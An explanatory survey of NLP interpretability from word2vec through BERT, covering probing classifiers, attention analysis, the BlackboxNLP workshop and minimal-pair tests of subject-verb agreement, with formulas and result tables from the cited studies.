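# Probing and attention analysis in the BERT era of NLP interpretability

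## Language models before and after BERT

Interpretability researchers in natural language processing (NLP) study what neural networks learn from text and how they compute their outputs. Many of their methods date from roughly 2015 to 2022. In those years, researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers networks compute internally. They examined attention weights, which control how a network combines information from different words. They tested networks on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and removed information from them to see what changed. From late 2018 they studied Google's model BERT more than any other, and this work became so common that it was named BERTology. They also spent much of this period arguing about whether their methods measured what they seemed to measure.

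A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers used in these operations, to reduce its errors. A language model is a program, nowadays nearly always a neural network, that estimates how likely each word is in a given context. The network computes intermediate lists of numbers, called vectors, in stages called layers. The vector it computes for a word or sentence at a given layer is called a representation.

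### Word vectors

Older NLP systems stored words as entries in a numbered list, which made *cat* no more similar to *dog* than to *parliament*. Word vectors replaced each entry with a set of numbers, typically a few hundred. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov et al., 2013) introduced word2vec, the method that made word vectors popular. In skip-gram, one of its two variants, every word starts with a vector of random numbers. The program takes a word from a text, uses its vector to predict the words up to ten places before and after it, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After billions of such steps, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

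The vectors captured relations between words as well as similarity. Earlier work had found that subtracting the vector for *Man* from *King* and adding *Woman* gives a vector whose closest word is *Queen*. Mikolov and colleagues assembled 19,544 such analogy questions (*big* is to *biggest* as *small* is to what?). Skip-gram vectors of 640 numbers gave exactly the right word for 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, though the model had no explicit training on superlatives or capital cities. The search excludes the words in the question, so the right answer only has to be the closest of the remaining words. This is a somewhat weaker result than the popular claim that it is the closest word of all.

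### Recurrent networks and ELMo

A word2vec vector is the same wherever the word occurs, so a *play* on Broadway and a *play* in baseball share one. A recurrent neural network avoids this by processing a sentence one word at a time and keeping a running summary, the hidden state. At step $t$ it combines the vector of the current word, $x_t$, with the previous hidden state:

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

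Plain recurrent networks are bad at long distances. In training, an error at the end of a text has to produce corrections at every earlier step, and the correction signal usually fades on the way back. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, dealt with this by adding a memory cell whose contents can pass from step to step unchanged. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step, control the cell. In the usual later version the memory $m_t$ and the hidden state are

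$$m_t = f_t\, m_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\, m_t$$

$g_t$ is the candidate new content. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old content stays, the input gate $i_t$ how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory reaches the hidden state. Many versions also squash $m_t$ into a fixed range before applying the output gate. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's network, called long short-term memory (LSTM), could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that the name comes from the memory cell being something in between a recurrent network's long-term memory, which is in its weights, and its short-term memory, which is in its fleeting activations.

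ELMo, short for "Embeddings from Language Models", used LSTMs to give each occurrence of a word its own vector. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained two-layer LSTMs on about 30 million sentences, one running forwards to predict the next word and one running backwards to predict the previous word, and joined their hidden states. They then froze the network, meaning that its weights no longer changed, and fed its representations into other systems as extra input. Each of those systems learned its own blend of the layers:

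$$\text{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j\, h_{k,j}$$

In this formula, $h_{k,j}$ is the vector for word $k$ at layer $j$ (layer 0 ignores context), the $s_j$ are positive weights that add up to 1, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. On a question-answering test, the addition raised one system's F1 score, which penalizes both missing and superfluous answers, from 81.1 to 85.8.

GloVe also gives each word one fixed vector, and the closest neighbours of *play* include *playing*, *game* and *football*. ELMo gives *play* a different vector in each sentence. Its vector in a sentence about a baseball fielder is close to its vector in another baseball sentence, and its vector in a sentence about a Broadway play is close to its vector in one about actors' roles.

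Peters and colleagues also tested what each layer represented. They trained a linear classifier, effectively a probe though they did not call it one, to predict each word's part of speech from one layer's vectors. It was 97.3% accurate on the first LSTM layer and 96.8% on the second. The second layer did better when they used the vectors to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, with an F1 of 69.0 compared with 67.4 for the first. They concluded that lower layers represent syntax better and higher layers represent meaning better. The gaps are small, but vectors from a translation network showed the same order on both tests.

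### Attention

Attention began as a repair to machine translation. The neural translation systems of 2014 compressed a whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their quality dropped on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of all the source words and gave the system a different mixture of them for each word of the translation. For output word $i$, with $s_{i-1}$ the state of the translating half of the network just before it:

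$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

In the first formula, a small network $a$, trained with the rest of the model, gives each source position a score. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The third uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the hidden states, and the network uses the result $c_i$ to choose the next word. Among systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, adding attention raised the English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

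The weights also form a readable grid of source words against output words. In one example, the French *zone économique européenne* aligns in reverse order with the English *European Economic Area*. Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted a weight as the importance of a source position to the next step. This interpretation became controversial after *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested it on text classifiers with the same kind of attention. It also calls for care because $h_j$ carries information about the rest of the sentence as well as word $j$, so a weight of 0.9 on $h_j$ is not quite a weight of 0.9 on that word.

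### The transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent part altogether. In their design, the transformer, information moves between words only through attention. The main form is self-attention, in which each position takes a weighted sum over the positions of its own sentence, itself included. The network multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Matching one position's query against all the keys gives the scores, and the values are the material that goes into the sum. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

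$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key. Without the division, keys with many dimensions would tend to produce large scores, and the softmax would then have very small gradients for training.

We can compute the new vector for *sleep* in the sentence *old dogs sleep* using invented numbers. The query for *sleep* is (2, 1, 0, 0), so $d_k = 4$ and the divisor is 2.

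| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| dogs | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| sleep | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The new vector is 0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (10, 10), or about (3.3, 9.1). Most of the second number comes from *dogs*. But if the value for *dogs* had been close to (0, 0), the word would have contributed almost nothing despite its weight of 0.67, so a word's contribution depends on its value as well as its attention weight.

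A transformer layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own three matrices. The original model had eight heads per layer. The layer joins their outputs and passes them through one more matrix, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The layer adds the input of both the attention step and the feed-forward step to that step's output, so a position's old vector carries over into the new one. The original model processes the source text with a stack of six such layers. Self-attention by itself ignores word order, so the network adds a position signal to the vectors that enter the first layer.

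The practical gain from self-attention was speed, because it handles all positions at once, while a recurrent network processes $n$ words in $n$ successive steps. Vaswani and colleagues also mentioned as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and printed examples of attention heads that seemed to follow the structure of sentences.

### BERT

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took the half of the transformer that processes input text and trained it as a general-purpose model of English. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each (144 in total), vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each (384 in total), vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. BERT splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. It adds separators after sentences and a marker at the start,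 whose final vector is used to classify the whole input.

BERT's training has two stages. The first, pre-training, needs only raw text, in this case 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. A standard language model predicts each word from the words before it. Devlin and colleagues wanted every layer to use the words on both sides, but then the network would have indirect access to the word it was predicting, which would make the task trivial. They therefore used masked-word prediction, in which the network predicts a random 15% of the tokens from the rest. Only 80% of the chosen tokens are replaced with a blank marker, because the marker never appears in later use. Another 10% are replaced with a random token, and 10% are left unchanged. The network also learns to predict whether one sentence actually followed another in the source text.

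The second stage, fine-tuning, adds a single output layer for the task and continues training all the weights on labelled examples. Each result in the BERT paper takes at most an hour to produce from the pre-trained model on one of Google's specialized processors.

BERT set records on eleven tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, BERT-large scored 80.5 where OpenAI's GPT, a left-to-right transformer, had scored 72.8. On SQuAD 1.1, where each answer is a passage in a Wikipedia text, the best BERT system reached an F1 of 93.2, compared with 91.2 for people. On the harder SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, people still scored higher, with 89.5 to BERT's 83.1. Much of BERT's performance depended on two-sided context, since a left-to-right version of BERT-base scored about ten points lower on SQuAD 1.1.

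A less famous result is better evidence of what BERT had learned. Devlin and colleagues also froze BERT-base and trained a separate small network on its vectors to find names in text. The small network scored 96.1, compared with 96.4 for full fine-tuning. Pre-training alone had therefore put most of what the task required into the vectors, in a form another network could use, even though nobody had given BERT a grammar or a list of names.

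Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) write in *A Primer in BERTology* that BERT clearly worked, but it was much less clear why. The transformer's design owes little to theories of human cognition, and the models were too large for most researchers to retrain in many variants and compare. Researchers could still download the finished model and take measurements inside it. By 2020, Rogers and colleagues could survey more than 150 studies of BERT.

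### Annotated text as test material

Checking whether representations contain grammar requires text in which people have already marked the grammar. The simplest marking is the part of speech. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) presented the Penn Treebank, over 4.5 million words of American English with 36 part-of-speech tags. Software assigned the initial tags, with error rates of 2 to 6% in its later versions, and annotators corrected them. Over half of the text is also marked with simplified sentence structure, which makes it a treebank.

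Many later studies use dependency trees. In a dependency tree, every word except the root depends on another word, and a label names the relation. In *old dogs sleep*, the verb *sleep* is the root, *dogs* depends on *sleep* as its subject, and *old* depends on *dogs* as its modifier. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme of 17 part-of-speech tags and 37 relations meant to fit all languages. Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* page lists 10 treebanks for January 2015 and 339, in 186 languages, for November 2025. A third common annotation marks named entities, which are phrases that contain the names of people, organizations or places. The example sentence in Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* contains *Ekeus* (a person), *U.N.* (an organization) and *Baghdad* (a location).

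These labels are partly conventions. Nivre and colleagues describe many of their special relations, such as those for coordination and ellipsis, as technical devices for forcing flat structures into a tree. The Penn annotators could give a word two tags when they couldn't decide. A classifier that recovers the labels from BERT's vectors therefore shows agreement with a particular annotation scheme, and a different scheme can give a different result.

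### Encoded and used

A property is encoded in a representation if one can predict it from the representation, and it is used if the network's output depends on it. A property can be encoded without being used. For example, smudged ink on a handwritten envelope may show that the writer is left-handed, and somebody with enough envelopes could learn to tell. The post office sorts by address, so a letter with the same address typed on a clean envelope would arrive at the same house.

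A probe can show that a network encodes information without showing that the network uses it. If a probe can tell from BERT's vector for *dogs* that the noun is plural, the vector encodes number. To find out whether BERT uses that information when it fills the blank in *old dogs ___*, one would have to remove it from the vector and see whether *sleep* becomes less likely relative to *sleeps*. Ian Tenney and colleagues wrote, in a line that Rogers and colleagues quote, that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used." They added that a probe may also miss a pattern that is there.

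## First probes and the BlackboxNLP workshop, 2015 to 2018

Before neural networks became standard, NLP systems commonly used features that people had chosen, such as each word's part of speech. Neural networks did better with raw text alone, which raised the question of whether they had learned equivalent features. In their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) describe much of the analysis work as an attempt to understand how networks capture these older linguistic concepts. Researchers often used probes for this.

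### The probing procedure

Researchers were training classifiers on word vectors by 2015, when Arne Köhn published *What's in an Embedding?*. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, cite Köhn's study as an earlier example of the approach. To probe a network for parts of speech, a researcher takes the following steps:

1. Train the network on its own task, or download a trained one, and freeze its weights.
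2. Run annotated sentences through the network and store each word's vector at one layer, together with the word's part-of-speech label.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the vector. Only the classifier's weights change.
4. Measure its accuracy on sentences kept out of the training, and compare this with a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common label.
5. Repeat with vectors from other layers or other networks, and compare the accuracies.

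For a property of a whole sentence, such as its tense, the probe gets one vector per sentence.

The simplest probe is linear. For a vector $h$ it computes a probability for every label:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per label, so each label's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, plus a constant from $b$. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p_c$ over the training examples, where $p_c$ is the probability the probe gives the correct label.

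A multilayer probe has at least one extra stage, called a hidden layer:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_2\, \text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe detect combinations that a linear probe can't. Suppose a noun is plural exactly when one of two numbers in its vector is high and the other is low. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates the plurals from the singulars, but a probe with a hidden layer can learn to separate them.

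A multilayer probe also has many more parameters than a linear one. With vectors of 1,000 numbers and 45 part-of-speech tags, a linear probe has about 45,000. Adding a hidden layer as wide as the input brings the total to just over a million, which gives the probe far more capacity to learn the task by itself.

### Grammar in translation networks

Some of the first studies probed translation systems. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, trained LSTM networks in which an encoder reduces an English sentence to a fixed-length vector and a decoder generates French or German from it. They left out attention so that the vector had to summarize the whole sentence. They ran 10,000 English sentences through the English-to-French encoder, trained a linear probe on 9,000 of the vectors to tell active from passive sentences, and tested it on the other 1,000.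 The probe was 92.8% accurate, compared with 82.8% for always answering "active".

Shi and colleagues also trained a network of the same kind as an autoencoder, which learns to copy its input, in this case English sentences. A probe on its vectors scored only 82.7%, no better than always giving the same answer. But the decoder reproduced the input from those vectors almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 89, so they must have contained the information that distinguishes active from passive sentences. Shi and colleagues wrote that this information was no longer "easily accessed". A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that information is missing.

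In a more ambitious test, Shi and colleagues kept each encoder frozen and trained a new decoder to output the sentence's full parse tree, written as a string of brackets and labels. The two translation encoders' trees scored about 80 F1 against the annotated trees. The autoencoder's trees scored 59, and those of a network trained for parsing from the start scored 90. The translation encoders' scores are somewhat inflated, because the scoring software accepted fewer than half of their trees. Many of the rejected trees had the wrong number of words.

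Belinkov and colleagues turned to morphology, the internal structure of words, which is much richer in Arabic than in English. They trained two-layer LSTM translation networks on TED talks and used probes with one hidden layer. The probe's part-of-speech accuracy was 80.3% for an Arabic-to-English network that learned a separate vector for every word and 93.7% for one that built its word vectors from letters. In an Arabic-to-Hebrew comparison, the gain was largest for words absent from the training data, at 37.6 percentage points. This makes sense because the Arabic definite article is a prefix, *Al-*, which a network that processes letters can detect on a word it has never encountered.

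Both studies compared layers. Shi and colleagues predicted the labels of single words better from the lower layer and the tense of the whole sentence better from the upper one. Belinkov and colleagues got better part-of-speech accuracy from the first layer than from the second, although adding the second layer improved the translations. They suggested that lower layers mainly represent the structure of words and higher layers meaning, but the part about meaning was a conjecture because they had no probe for it. ELMo's layers later showed a similar order.

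Belinkov and colleagues trained networks to translate the same Arabic sentences into English, German and Hebrew, then probed the Arabic vectors. The vectors predicted Arabic morphology best when the network translated into English, worse for German and worst for Hebrew, even though English has the least morphology of the three and Hebrew's is the most like Arabic's. The English system may have done best because it translated better, but a high score on the training task is not enough to produce good vectors for morphology. An Arabic autoencoder had a far higher BLEU score than any of the translation systems, yet its vectors predicted morphology less well.

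### Information and accessibility

An autoencoder's vectors can contain nearly everything in a sentence and still be of little use to a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, treated this gap more formally, in networks that classify images. Let $X$ be the correct category of an image, $Y$ the representation at one layer and $Z$ the representation at the next, which the network computes from $Y$ alone. Then

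$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A deeper layer can't contain more information about the category than an earlier one, and no layer can contain more than the original pixels.

Their linear probes nevertheless did better with depth. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last layer probed. So a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, and a network can make information easier to use while losing some of it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion quickly.

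Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, which measure temperature at many places without changing it. They built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut past the first half. The network then learned its task, and only the probes revealed that the bypassed half was doing nothing useful.

These probes predicted the same categories that the network had to output, so there was little doubt that the network used the information. In NLP the labels usually come from linguists, so a probe's success is weaker evidence that the network uses the information.

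### What fits in a sentence vector

In 2016 many researchers were looking for a general-purpose way to turn a sentence into a single vector. They usually tested the vectors on practical tasks, such as detecting whether a review is positive, but these tests reveal little about what the vectors contain. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used probes on three simpler tasks, with 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The first task was to predict which of eight ranges the sentence's length fell in, using only the sentence vector. The second was to predict whether a word was in the sentence, using the sentence vector and the word's vector. The third was to predict which of two words in the sentence came first, using the sentence vector and both words' vectors.

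They compared an LSTM autoencoder with a plain average of word2vec vectors. The LSTM vectors gave 82 to 87% accuracy on length at all but the smallest sizes, and up to 91% on word order. But the averages reached up to 65% on length, where guessing the most common range gives 20%, and up to 70% on order, where chance is 50%. An average does not depend on word order, and it should not preserve the number of words in the sentence either.

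Adi and colleagues investigated both surprises. The explanation for sentence length is mathematical. If word vectors behave like independent random vectors centred on zero, with an average squared length of $L^2$, then the average $\bar{w}$ of $n$ of them has an expected squared length of

$$E\,\lVert \bar{w} \rVert^2 = \frac{L^2}{n}$$

The average vector for a 20-word sentence then has about half the norm of the one for a 5-word sentence, and a probe can use this difference to predict sentence length. When Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, accuracy fell only slightly, as this explanation predicts.

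For word order, they retrained the probe without the sentence vector. Using only the two word vectors, it scored only about 3 points lower than when it also had the averaged sentence vector. It had mostly learned which words tend to come first in English, so its accuracy was not evidence that the averaged vector encoded order. Accuracy fell much more when they removed the LSTM sentence vectors, which showed that these did encode order. This is an early example of a control that changed the interpretation of a probing result.

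Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, extended the approach to ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. They also removed shortcuts. In the tense task, for example, no main verb form appears in both training and test sentences, so the probe can't memorize that *lied* is past. The table gives accuracies in percent for averaged word vectors and for a bidirectional LSTM encoder from an English-to-French translation network.

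| Task: the probe predicts... | Most common answer | Averaged word vectors | Translation encoder | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sentence's length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 80.1 | 100 |
| which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 58.3 | 100 |
| the depth of its parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| its sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
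| the tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| whether the subject is singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| whether the object is singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| whether a random word replaces a noun or verb | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| whether two joined clauses are in reverse order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

Three of the encoder's scores are above the ceiling. Parsing software produced the labels for the tree, tense and number tasks, and the ceiling is the share of 200 hand-checked sentences that the software labelled correctly. A probe can exceed it by reproducing the software's mistakes. Conneau and colleagues suspected this of another encoder, which scored even higher and had been trained to output the same software's parse trees. The ceilings are also uncertain by several points because they are based on only 200 sentences.

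The averaged vectors' 89.1% accuracy on tense is weak evidence that they encode which verb is the main one, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb has the same tense as most of the sentence's verbs. A classifier can therefore usually get the right answer from a vector that records only which tense is most common in the sentence.

Probing scores also didn't predict which vectors were most useful. Encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did best on the practical tasks, but translation encoders did better on most of the probing tasks. Across more than 40 kinds of sentence vector, accuracy on the word-content task correlated positively with every practical task. Conneau and colleagues concluded that information about which words a sentence contains was enough to do fairly well on these tasks. The correlation is therefore evidence about the tasks as much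 as about the vectors.

### Testing a hypothesis about an algorithm

A probe can also test a guess about the steps of a network's computation. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small recurrent networks to solve arithmetic expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one symbol at a time. Their best recurrent network had a hidden state of only 15 numbers, but they still could not work out its method by plotting those numbers. Plots can reveal that a single number responds to minus signs, for example, but they miss anything spread over several numbers.

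They described two strategies the network might use. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results. The cumulative strategy adds or subtracts each number immediately, so besides the running total, the network only has to store which signs apply. The hidden state should hold different values under each strategy. After the 3 in the example, the recursive strategy gives −1, the value of the innermost bracket so far, and the cumulative strategy gives 5 − (2 − 3) = 6.

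Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each strategy's value from the hidden state at every step. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. The researchers concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

The same type of probe tested both hypotheses on the same vectors, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.52 is more informative than either number alone. The fit was still imperfect. The probe's predictions changed smoothly where the strategy jumps from one value to the next, and they were poor for expressions with brackets nested on the right. Hupkes and colleagues thought a version of the strategy that integrates information more gradually would fit better.

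### Early disagreements about probes

Early authors differed in how much they inferred from a probe's accuracy. Hupkes and colleagues made one of the stronger claims, that high accuracy indicates the network computes the information. Conneau and colleagues took a probe's success to mean that the encoder stores the information in readable form. Belinkov and colleagues called accuracy a proxy for the quality of a representation. If Adi and colleagues couldn't train a classifier to predict a property, they took it not to be encoded, though they immediately qualified this to "not encoded in a useful way".

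None of these inferences establishes that the network uses the information, a problem that already worried Hupkes and colleagues. They used linear probes because a probe should read out what is present, not do complex computations of its own. They thought the network's gates would have needed a non-linear probe, but that such a probe might infer features the network does not use.

Alain and Bengio also kept to linear probes. Training one is a convex problem with no false minima, so the result doesn't depend on where training starts. They considered multilayer probes premature. They pointed out that very large models can learn even random labels, and that measurements from a probe that did the same would be meaningless.

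Belinkov and colleagues defended non-linear probes, arguing that a non-linear classifier should be able to extract the information from a good representation. They had also tried linear probes and found lower accuracies but similar trends. Shi and colleagues' tree-writing decoder was highly non-linear, so they compared every result with the autoencoder and the parser instead of drawing conclusions from absolute scores alone.

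Conneau and colleagues ran linear probes and probes with a hidden layer on the same vectors. The results were mostly close, which suggested to them that a linear probe can extract most of the properties. For the English-to-French encoder, the hidden layer helped most on the hardest task, tree depth, where it raised accuracy from 45.7% to 51.7%. This could mean that the vectors encode tree depth in a complicated form, or that the bigger probe computed more of the answer itself. The accuracies alone can't distinguish between these explanations. They also found that an encoder with random weights did surprisingly well on several tasks, a result that became important in later disputes over what probes measure.

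### BlackboxNLP and a track at ACL

By 2018 enough people were doing this kind of work to fill a workshop. Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Tal Linzen organized BlackboxNLP that October at EMNLP, a major NLP conference. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), they reported that the workshop received 75 submissions and that more than 600 of the conference's attendees signed up. They described contributions from computer vision, speech processing, formal linguistics and psycholinguistics as well as NLP, and hoped that more neuroscientists would join.

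Probing was one of the workshop's four main themes. The technique still had no settled name, and the workshop report lists "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier", "probing" and "decoding" as terms for it. Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award for using probes to locate and then adjust a language model's information about singular and plural.

In work on the second theme, researchers changed a network's input and measured the effect. One study found that removing punctuation hurt neural parsers more than it hurt the previous generation of parsers. A third group of researchers designed networks to be easier to interpret. The fourth theme was artificial languages, in which the experimenter controls every regularity. Two teams trained recurrent networks to recognize strings of correctly matched brackets, and both found that the networks handled short strings but generalized poorly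 to strings longer than those in training. Recurrent networks were still a frequent subject. The report describes two submissions that analysed the inside of a transformer.

Alishahi and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no consensus on how to evaluate an analysis method. Several submissions only checked whether the results matched existing intuitions. Others asked people to rate explanations of a model's decisions. The organizers objected that an explanation can seem reasonable to people without describing what caused the model's decision. They considered agreeing on evaluation methods a major challenge for the immediate future.

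The main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave the subject its own track in 2020, one of four new tracks that year. In ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020), the program chairs explained that, with everyone striving for better performance, understanding how the best models behave "becomes critical". The track, Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP, drew 95 submissions, while the tagging and parsing track drew 60, according to ACL's *General Conference Statistics* (2020). The conference accepted 29 of the 95 (30.5%), compared with 25.2% of papers across the whole conference, excluding those withdrawn or rejected without review.

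## Testing grammar with agreement and minimal pairs, 2016 to 2026

A probe requires labelled examples and a second network, but researchers can also test grammar without training anything. In targeted syntactic evaluation, they compare the probability a language model gives to a correct form with the probability it gives to an incorrect one. The sentences containing the two forms are a minimal pair, meaning they differ in one respect and only one is grammatical.

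English present-tense verbs agree with their subject in number. In *the keys to the cabinet are rusty*, the subject is *keys*, so the verb must be plural, but the noun closest to the verb is the singular *cabinet*. A noun like *cabinet*, which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. People sometimes make the verb agree with the attractor by mistake, and a model that only tracked the most recent noun would always do so.

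A left-to-right language model gives a sentence of $n$ words the probability

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Researchers can compare the probabilities of the two verb forms or of the two complete sentences. Suppose that after *the keys to the cabinet* a model gives *is* a probability of 0.020 and *are* 0.015. The model fails if researchers compare only the verbs. Suppose it then gives *rusty* a probability of 0.002 after *is* and 0.004 after *are*. The first five words are the same in both sentences, so their probabilities cancel out. Multiplying the remaining probabilities gives 0.00004 for the wrong sentence and 0.00006 for the right one, so the model passes on complete sentences. In both methods, only which probability is higher matters, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

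### Wikipedia sentences and nonsense sentences

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. They trained a small LSTM to read each sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong 0.83% of the time. A version that received only the common nouns was wrong 4.2% of the time, so most of the sentences were easy. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor (a noun that differs in number from the subject), the full network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. With four attractors, its error rate was 17.6%, compared with up to 84% for the noun-only versions.

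That network had been trained directly on this task. An LSTM of the same size, trained as an ordinary language model, made 6.78% errors overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Linzen and colleagues also tested a Google language model with 1.04 billion parameters, which was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. They concluded that a network does not learn this kind of grammar from predicting the next word and needs more direct training.

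This conclusion held for less than two years. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained larger LSTM language models on Wikipedia and tuned them carefully. On Linzen and colleagues' sentences, their English model nearly matched the network trained on the agreement task.

Gulordava and colleagues also removed a possible shortcut. In *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, a model can choose *bark* because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. They took sentences from treebanks in four languages and replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and form. *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. At least three words separated the two words that had to agree. The table gives accuracies in percent. The 5-gram model is a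 baseline that uses counts of sequences of up to five words.

| Language | Original sentences in the test | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | 5-gram, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

Italian speakers who did the same test scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only about 3 points more than the LSTM on each. The English result is the weakest evidence because it is based on 41 sentences and two constructions. Some of the "errors" are also debatable. For example, in *if you have any questions or needs*, the form counted as wrong, *needs*, is a valid noun.

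### Constructed sentences and BERT

The most demanding constructions are rare in real text, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates with short word lists. They compared the probabilities of the complete sentences in each pair and asked people online to choose the better one.

The usual form of this test doesn't work for BERT, because BERT doesn't predict words from left to right. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, replaced the verb or pronoun with BERT's blank marker and compared BERT's scores for the two forms. The table combines accuracies from both studies, in percent, with the tested word in bold.

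| Example | 5-gram | LSTM | BERT-base | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the author **laughs** | 79 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| the bankers knew the officer **smiles** | 79 | 99 | 83 | 93 |
| the farmer near the parents **smiles** | 50 | 57 | 85 | 85 |
| the author that the ministers like **laughs** | 50 | 50 | 89 | 85 |
| the author that the ministers **like** laughs | 50 | 84 | 95 | 78 |
| the manager that the architects like doubted **himself** | 50 | 55 | 80 | 87 |

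The LSTM's 50% in the fourth row is an average over very different results. The model was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, but only 18% of the time in sentences like *the authors that the minister likes laugh*, where the attractor is singular and the subject is plural.

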